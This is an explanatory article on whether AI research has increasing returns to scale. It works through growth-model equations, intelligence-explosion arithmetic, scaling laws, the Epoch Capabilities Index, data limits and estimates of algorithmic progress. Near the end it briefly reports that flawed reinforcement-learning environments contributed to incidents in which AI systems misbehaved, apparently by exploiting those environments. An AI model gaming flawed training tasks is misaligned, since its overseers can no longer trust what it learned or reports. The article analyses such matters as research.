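# Are returns to scale in AI development increasing? What growth models and the evidence say

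## What does it mean for AI development to have increasing returns?

Returns to scale describe how much the output of a process rises when all of its inputs rise in the same proportion. A bakery that doubles its ovens, flour and bakers has constant returns if it bakes twice as many loaves, increasing returns if it bakes more than twice as many, and decreasing returns if it bakes fewer. Economists developed the idea for firms and later for whole economies. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence because AI systems have started to do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

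When the output of a process becomes one of its inputs, the process can speed up without outside help, continue at the same pace, or peter out, depending on its returns. People use "returns" to mean at least four different things, and they often use a fact about one to argue about another.

### What goes into a model

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. The remaining error is the pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats as a measure of how well the raw model compresses information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This teaches the model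 skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as an assistant.

The work around those stages is partly engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, monitoring training) and partly research, which Anthropic describes as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, though these headcounts also include people who do no research.

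The next input is data, which developers improve as well as collect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of each year's public training recipe and each year's public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest training runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio between these two gains may not hold for the big developers.

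Three uses of computing power, or compute, matter here. Training compute goes into the models that a company releases. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models, including those that now do research inside the company. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

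The public knows less about inference for research than about any other input. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on it. The nearest available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation among three things the company now measures for the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July 2026.

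AI developers' use of compute has grown very quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both companies' totals include the compute that serves paying customers. Because staff, data and compute all grew at once, the historical record alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

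### Putting numbers on a response

Economists separate the inputs with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a one percent change in one input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

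The exponents, which are assumed rather than measured, are the elasticities, so one percent more labour raises progress by about 0.55%. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both exactly doubles it. This imaginary laboratory therefore has diminishing returns to each input alone but constant returns to scale.

Software progress can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that cover more of the training process are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives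 a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain probably comes from better data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much training compute while algorithmic efficiency doubles, its effective compute grows eightfold, as if it had used eight times the compute with its old methods. This assumes that a new method helps small and large runs equally, which is doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked at small runs and could account for less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

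### Ideas and machines

An algorithm can be used in many places at once, while a chip or a researcher cannot. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference, and Jones (2019) sets out the argument. To double its output of computers, a firm can build a second factory identical to its first, with identical workers and materials. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles the output, at least as a benchmark. The firm does not have to invent the computer again, because both factories can use the same design, and so could a thousand more without making the design scarcer.

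So doubling the ordinary inputs while also improving the design more than doubles output. Suppose a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that is 20% more efficient. The method applies to every chip, so effective compute rises by a factor of 2.4. In this sense AI development has increasing returns almost by definition, as does every industry that relies on ideas.

In Jones's model in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, increasing returns alone are not enough to sustain growth. The economy's long-run growth rate equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort, so an economy whose research effort stops growing will eventually stop growing too, however freely its ideas circulate. Human research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, but AI systems might remove that limit, since better ideas about AI could enlarge the research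 workforce.

### Four meanings of "returns"

When Anthropic describes a possible future in which "returns to scale diminish", it means that scaling up compute and data may not produce research judgement. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) uses increasing returns to mean that a dollar spent on running AI models ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output, after all the effects on research and investment. Returns could diminish in Anthropic's sense while increasing in the paper's sense.

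For returns to a larger training run, the input is training compute and the output is capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using its data, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at about 6.5 index points for each natural-log unit of compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and adds the same 4.5 points, so returns look sharply diminishing. But they also measure capability by the exponential of the index, which gives an elasticity of 6.5: one percent more compute brings about 6.5% more "capability". Capability has no natural unit, so whether returns diminish here depends on the unit chosen.

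**Returns to more researchers at one time.** Lambda is the elasticity of the pace of discovery with respect to research effort, for a given stock of known methods. If lambda is 0.5, a company that quadruples its research effort only doubles its pace of discovery. Lambda falls below 1 when people duplicate each other's work, or when the most valuable work is hard to split up.

The quantity r measures returns to accumulated research. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when all the research ever done doubles. As Epoch AI explains it, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples. It equals lambda divided by beta, where lambda is lower when researchers get in each other's way more, and beta describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find as methods accumulate. A crowded field with a lambda of 0.5 can still have an r of 2 if beta is 0.25, so evidence of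 crowding does not settle how much research yields in the long run.

**Returns around the whole loop.** The last question is whether better AI adds enough research to make the next improvement come sooner, with human labour and compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues answer it by multiplying the elasticities of each step in the loop, from efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort back to efficiency. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, the next improvement comes sooner if r exceeds 1.

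A small example shows how far apart the answers can lie. A developer has a fixed stock of training compute, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles its effective compute and adds 4.5 index points. AI systems do all its research. Each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research work as the last, and each 4.5 points make the AI workforce 2.5 times as productive. (The 4.5 comes from the estimate above; the 2.5 is made up.)

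| Doubling of efficiency | Index points gained | Work needed | Work per month | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Second | 4.5 | 24 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Third | 4.5 | 48 | 6.25 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 96 | 15.6 | 6.1 |

To gain the same 18 points through compute alone, the developer would need a training run 16 times as large, and the last 4.5 points would take eight times as much extra compute as the first 4.5. Research also gets harder at every step, but the doublings keep speeding up because the workforce improves by more than the work required for each one increases.

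The result depends on the invented productivity multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, every doubling would take the developer 12 months, while at 1.5 successive doublings would take 12, 16, 21 and 28 months. Cunningham and colleagues very roughly estimate that each index point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to a multiplier of roughly 1.5, which is below the 2 needed to keep doubling times constant, though they think the figure has been rising.

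### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea that such a loop might run away predates these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

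The conclusion also requires that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 16 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 8 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the series never reaches 32 points above the first machine.

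Later writers expressed the missing premise as a quantity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the argument as a question about how fast a mind's abilities grow when it uses them to improve itself. Davidson and colleagues describe an economic model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability, with a single number for the returns. If returns decrease, growth slows toward zero. If they increase, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, so the equation must fail before then. Some economists use "intelligence explosion" only for this second case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it more loosely, for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less.

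Feedback by itself is common. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, as Chan and colleagues point out, yet steady progress in hardware has taken more and more research labour. They think research on AI software may differ because AI systems could do a growing share of it, so each advance would speed up more of the research. They also list constraints that could still slow this feedback. Experiments need compute, training needs data, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps also take time however good the researcher is. For example, a long training run can last three months or more.

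## When does a growth model predict that self-improvement will speed up?

In the simplest growth models, one exponent decides whether feedback makes progress speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 + phi)

where A is the level of a technology and dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. They apply it to technology in general and also to an AI system that works on improving itself. The parameter phi sums up everything that makes progress easier or harder as A rises.

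Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate (the proportional rise per unit of time), which equals A^phi. If phi is zero, the growth rate is constant and A doubles at regular intervals. If phi is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. If phi is positive, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose A starts at 1. If phi is −1, A grows by one unit per unit of time, so successive doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. If phi is +1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), and the doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a unit. Infinitely many doublings fit before t = 1, and A goes to infinity as t approaches 1. For any positive phi and starting level A0, this finite-time singularity occurs at time 1/(phi × A0^phi).

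Progress continues even when the growth rate falls. Under this equation, A eventually passes every level, even when phi is negative, whereas the halving gains in the chain of machines added up to a finite limit. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and decelerating cases. A fizzle in this sense can still bring a great deal of progress, but at a declining percentage rate.

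The infinity at the other extreme is not a forecast either, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it. Exponential growth describes the early part of many processes that later level off, and he thinks faster-than-exponential growth could likewise describe an early stretch well.

### Why human research needs a growing workforce

To find out how large phi is, economists need a model of research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed one for whole economies. Earlier models implied that a larger research effort would bring permanently faster growth, and the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. Jones's law of research, the core of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, is

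dA/dt ∝ E^lambda × A^(1 − beta)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", E is research effort, and lambda and beta have the same meanings as before. Dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A ∝ E^lambda / A^beta

so extra effort pushes the growth rate up and past progress pushes it down. If beta lies between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps researchers to make the next improvement of a given absolute size, but not by enough to keep the percentage gains steady. Above 1, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder.

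If a laboratory has a fixed number of researchers, E is constant and the growth rate of A falls in proportion to A^(−beta). This is the equation of Aghion and colleagues with phi equal to −beta. Each doubling of A takes 2^beta times as long as the one before. If beta is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 9, 18 and 36 months.

For the laboratory to keep up a steady pace, E^lambda has to rise as fast as A^beta. In terms of growth rates, this means

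growth rate of A = (lambda / beta) × growth rate of E = r × growth rate of E

With an r of 2, a research workforce that grows by 10% a year can sustain growth of about 20% a year in efficiency.

Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a good example. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* reports that after roughly fifty years, doubling a chip's density took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. With lambda at 1, this implies a beta of only about 0.2. Each doubling then needs about 15% more effort than the previous one, which compounds to 18-fold over about 21 doublings.

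### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a stock of chips that stays the same size, and that the effective size of this AI workforce doubles whenever A doubles. Then E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E in Jones's law gives

dA/dt ∝ (kA)^lambda × A^(1 − beta) ∝ A^(1 + lambda − beta)

This is the equation of Aghion and colleagues once more, now with phi equal to lambda − beta. The growth rate is proportional to A^(lambda − beta), so it rises with A if lambda exceeds beta. Since r is lambda divided by beta, that is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. (The ratio is only useful when beta is positive. If ideas were not getting harder to find at all, any positive lambda would produce acceleration.)

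Each doubling of A has two effects. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^lambda, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^beta. In the earlier example of a crowded field, where lambda is 0.5 and beta is 0.25, doubling the workforce would by itself raise the growth rate by 41%, but because the remaining ideas are harder, the growth rate rises by only about 19%. With a fixed human workforce, only the second effect operates, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 16%.

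Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up two feedbacks from existing methods to new discoveries. The direct one has an elasticity of 1 − beta in Jones's law. The indirect one works through the abilities of the AI systems doing the research, and has an elasticity of lambda when E is proportional to A. Progress accelerates if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, which means that lambda must exceed beta.

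The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + lambda − beta, rather than for the ratio of lambda to beta. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but confusing them can give a badly wrong idea of the speed. In the crowded field above, the ratio is 2 while Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### More researchers or better ones?

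The derivation needs research effort to rise in proportion to A. How plausible this is depends on what A measures.

It is easiest to defend if A is inference efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Suppose a developer's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If one of those researchers finds a way to run the same model on half the compute, the same chips can run 20,000. Epoch AI defines A this way in its model, as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of compute produces.

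Ord objects to calling the result an intelligence explosion. The number of researchers rises sharply, but each is no cleverer than before, so he prefers "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He treats this result as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that helped more.

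Algorithmic efficiency, however, concerns the compute needed to train a model. When that compute halves, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can train a more capable model but does not automatically get twice as many researchers. To keep E proportional to A here, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with the gain in capability, which they call "potentially questionable".

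The assumption could understate the value of a more capable model because, as they point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. It could also overstate that value, because a model might improve mostly at things that don't help much with research.

If E rises as A^m instead of in proportion to A, then by the same algebra progress accelerates only when r exceeds 1/m. For the imaginary developer in the earlier table, a productivity multiplier of 2 gives m = 1, which is the proportional case. A multiplier of 1.5 gives an m of about 0.58, so r would have to be above 1.7 for progress to accelerate.

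The derivation works best for inference efficiency, but existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency or, in one of Epoch AI's cases, sample efficiency (how much experience a system needs to learn). Epoch AI warns that neither measure exactly matches its model, and Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and inference. Historical estimates of r above 1 therefore don't quite show that the theory's condition is met.

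### How quickly would it speed up?

Chan and colleagues work through an example with lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01, the averages of central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data limits it.

Here phi is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.

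For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log2(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, an amount of progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The full series of doublings also adds up to a finite time, about 19 months. So the tenfold speed-up arrives only about two months before the singularity, where the equation certainly fails. For any positive phi, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time to the singularity. The 17-month figure is therefore credible only if the equation still works very close to the point where it breaks down.

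The lambda of 1.40 is also strange. It implies that ten times as many researchers working at once would make discoveries 25 times as fast. Growth theorists normally expect duplicated work to keep lambda at or below 1. Ord states Jones's law with that cap, though *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* permits any positive lambda. The estimate may be high because compute was growing alongside the number of researchers, so some of compute's contribution was attributed to them. Chan and colleagues warn that this kind of confusion would bias r upwards.

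With lambda at 1, which is within the cap, beta has to be 0.72 to keep r at about 1.39. The table also includes a lambda of 0.5, which represents a more crowded field. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| Lambda | Beta | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until the pace is ten times faster | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 | 370-fold |
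| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 | 3,700-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 | 14 million-fold |

(The 17-month result belongs to Chan and colleagues. The rows for the lower lambdas, and the whole last column, are new calculations with the same formula.)

All three fields have the same r, and progress accelerates in all of them, but a tenfold speed-up takes anywhere from under a year and a half to more than three and a half years. The times differ because phi equals lambda × (1 − 1/r), so r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but the strength of the acceleration also depends on lambda. If lambda is at most 1 and beta is positive, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before it.

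The last column may matter even more than the months. With a lambda of 1.40, efficiency has to improve 370-fold before the pace is ten times faster. With a lambda of 0.5, it has to improve 14 million-fold, and it's far from clear that so much improvement is possible. So even if two fields have the same r, one could speed up greatly while the other runs out of possible improvements long before its pace changes much.

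Ord's exponent is also 1.39 in the first row because beta happens to be close to 1 there. In the other two rows, the exponent is 1.28 and 1.14.

The starting pace also matters, because the time each later doubling takes scales with the time the first one takes. If training efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the falling cost of matching GPT-2's pretraining loss suggests, the first doubling takes about nine months and the 17 months become nearly three years. If it grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the 17 months become about 14.

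Both calculations assume that the automated laboratory starts at the pace of today's laboratories, but the switch to AI researchers could itself change the pace. The constant k, which sets how much research effort the chips supply at a given level of A, affects how fast progress is at the start but not whether it accelerates. With a lambda of 1, an AI workforce that supplied ten times the research effort of the present one would shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to about two weeks. This jump could happen even with an r below 1, though progress would then slow from its new, higher rate.

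### What the equation leaves out

Research effort in the example consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects experiments to be important for finding more efficient methods. If software progress does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, the model overstates the case for acceleration, because a doubled AI workforce might spend much of its time waiting to use the same chips.

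In another respect the model is pessimistic, because it holds the stock of chips fixed while real developers keep buying more. Suppose r is less than 1 but the compute that runs AI researchers grows at a steady rate. Research effort then grows with both the chips and the efficiency of the software, and the same algebra gives a steady state:

growth rate of A = r / (1 − r) × growth rate of compute

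With an r of 0.8 and a stock of chips that doubles every year, efficiency would settle at four doublings a year. A human workforce that doubled every year would sustain only 0.8 doublings a year at the same r. So an r below 1 rules out acceleration on fixed compute, but allows very fast progress as long as the stock of chips keeps growing. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the economy can also use its growing output to build more of the machines that do research. This creates a feedback loop through machines in addition to the one through ideas, which makes acceleration easier to get.

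Full automation is another strong assumption. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI can do only some research tasks, and the others are hard to replace, scarce human labour determines the pace of progress. Progress may still be much faster than without AI, but growth does not explode. Replacing kA with a mixture of human and AI effort can therefore change the model's prediction substantially, even if humans contribute only a small part of the work.

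Beta might also change when AI takes over research. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is the burden of knowledge, meaning that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI system might be able to take in far more of what is already known. The second is that researchers have already found the easier ideas, which would be a problem for AI researchers too. In the paper's analogy, AI might improve the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the historical slowdown, a beta measured on human researchers is too high for AI, but if the slowdown is mostly because the easier ideas are gone, that beta may be about right.

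The equation also ignores delays. It assumes that each gain in A adds to the research workforce at once, whereas a real developer has to test an improvement, train a new model and put it to work. Ord argues that a singularity is impossible unless the time between model generations shrinks towards zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

Chan and colleagues note that economists have mostly checked these models against growth of a few percent a year. In the worked example, efficiency starts out growing more than sixfold a year and then accelerates, and lambda and beta might not stay constant at such rates. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages could weaken the feedback well before that. An acceleration could therefore be brief. If r in the worked example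 dropped below 1 after three doublings, efficiency would have risen eightfold in less than a year, and the pace of progress would have peaked at a little over twice its starting level before declining.

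## How does AI capability respond to more compute, more data and better algorithms?

A better training method speeds up AI research only if it leads to a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues consider this link between efficiency and capability the best-measured step in the feedback loop. Developers have studied it closely because they want to know how much a larger training run will improve a model before they pay for the run.

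### What ten times more compute buys

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that pretraining loss falls in a very regular pattern as developers add compute, text and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected this advice, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake to the small size of the 2020 models and to how the experiments counted parameters and set up training.

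Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. No model can get below the first term, 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

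With a budget of 6 × 10^23 operations, the formula's best split is about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.929. The table shows the effect of more compute, first for a developer who can enlarge both the model and the training text, and then for one who has run out of text.

| Training compute | Loss if model and text both grow | Loss if text stays at 3 trillion tokens |
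|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.929 | 1.929 |
| 10× | 1.858 | 1.871 |
| 100× | 1.808 | 1.844 |
| 1,000× | 1.773 | 1.832 |

In the middle column, ten times more compute is enough to train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, which removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so successive increases lower the loss by 0.071, 0.050 and 0.035. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

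The exact rate depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Tenfold more compute removed only 19% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

### Why small gains in loss can bring large gains in ability

A loss of 1.929 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing among 6.9 equally likely options. Ten times more compute reduces the 6.9 to 6.4, which seems like a small improvement for the added cost.

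But loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and only ten depend on working something out, such as the result of a calculation. If a model raises the probability it gives the right token in those ten places from 10% to 90%, it goes from usually wrong to usually right on the part that matters. Yet its average loss falls by just 0.022, less than a third of the drop from the first tenfold increase in compute.

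Small gains in per-step accuracy also make a large difference on long tasks. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task 13% of the time. At 99% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61%. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that the system can complete half the time. So steady proportional cuts in the error rate look like diminishing returns on a plot of accuracy but can look like exponential growth on a plot of task length.

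Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability scale that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

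### A common scale for capability

Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are poor yardsticks for long-run progress, since models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

expected score = S(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

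where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all 1,324 known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them.

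The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and likens the index to an IQ test. Equal steps on the index count as equal gains in capability only because of the curve that Ho and colleagues chose. The index also shares the faults of benchmarks, which developers can train for, and it may give a low score to a model that excels at one thing.

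On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope is 6.5 points per natural-log unit, so doubling compute adds 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15. Epoch AI compares these points with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, ten times more compute would allow tasks about eight times as long, even though it lowers the loss only from 1.93 to 1.86.

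The estimate of 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute may be too high. It comes from comparing many different models, and those with more compute are often newer and also used better methods, which may account for some of the gains. Comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods is a cleaner test. Meta's largest Llama 2 model used ten times the compute of its smallest, and Epoch AI scores them at 113.6 and 98.4. That 15-point gap closely matches the estimate. In the later Llama 3.1 family, however, about 50 times more compute brought only 13.6 points, or 3.5 per natural-log unit. Ho and colleagues found the same discrepancy and could not explain it.

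The historical trend raises a similar doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 6.5 points per unit, that growth alone should have raised the best score by nine or ten points a year. Yet from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about six points a year. Either the record-setting models used less compute than the general trend suggests, or the 6.5-point slope is too high.

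A lower slope would make self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach, if algorithmic gains work like extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that with an r of 1 and a slope of 6.5, each index point has to add about 15% to research productivity. With a slope of 3.5, it would have to add about 29%.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. If GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, the 15.5-point gap between them is about what an elevenfold increase in compute would produce at the usual slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that is close to this, in which the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining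 compute. Reasoning models cost much more to run, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

### When human text runs short

In the right-hand column of the loss table, the developer has no more text and can only build larger models. The first tenfold increase in compute still lowers the loss fairly well, but the third lowers it by just 0.012, about a third of the reduction it would bring with enough text. Even an infinitely large model trained on those 3 trillion tokens could not reach a loss below 1.821. A developer with plenty of text would match that loss with about 50 times the original compute.

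Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the internet will probably not supply new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. People can write new training material, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own.

Developers can also have models write training text. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't by itself give the most capable model anything better to learn from.

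Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can do that. If a program checks the model's attempts at a mathematics problem, nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can find methods that no human has shown it. The same approach works for code, which a program can run and test. Developers need suitable tasks with reliable automatic scoring, which they call environments. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of them, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

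The main uncertainty about data is how far the approach extends. Chan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology, feedback may have to come from slow, noisy or expensive experiments. Feedback is much easier to get in AI research, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. A shortage of data might therefore hold back AI in many other fields while hardly affecting its ability to improve AI.

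Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining text is a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help build future environments. They also cite an argument that data won't become a bottleneck because most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same amount of text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on the estimates behind this argument, calls them "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the statistical procedure could reverse the result.

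### Algorithmic progress as what compute does not explain

AI researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the rise in capability should have come from extra compute and treat the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists often measure a country's technological progress in much the same way, as the growth left over after accounting for additional workers and machines.

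Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the recipe, which covers both algorithms and data. They first estimated k from the three Llama families, where the recipe stays the same while compute varies, and got an average of 0.168 (on a scale with larger units than the published index). They then calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. So the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

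The answer is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. If more compute raises capability only slightly, algorithms must have contributed more of the observed gain, and each point they contributed is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

The same calculation works with the published index. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold. A slope of 6.5 then implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.9-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 slope of 3.5 implies twelvefold growth. The result also depends on the growth of training compute, for which public figures since 2024 are poor. If compute did not grow at all, even the slope of 6.5 would imply an 8.6-fold gain. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capability.

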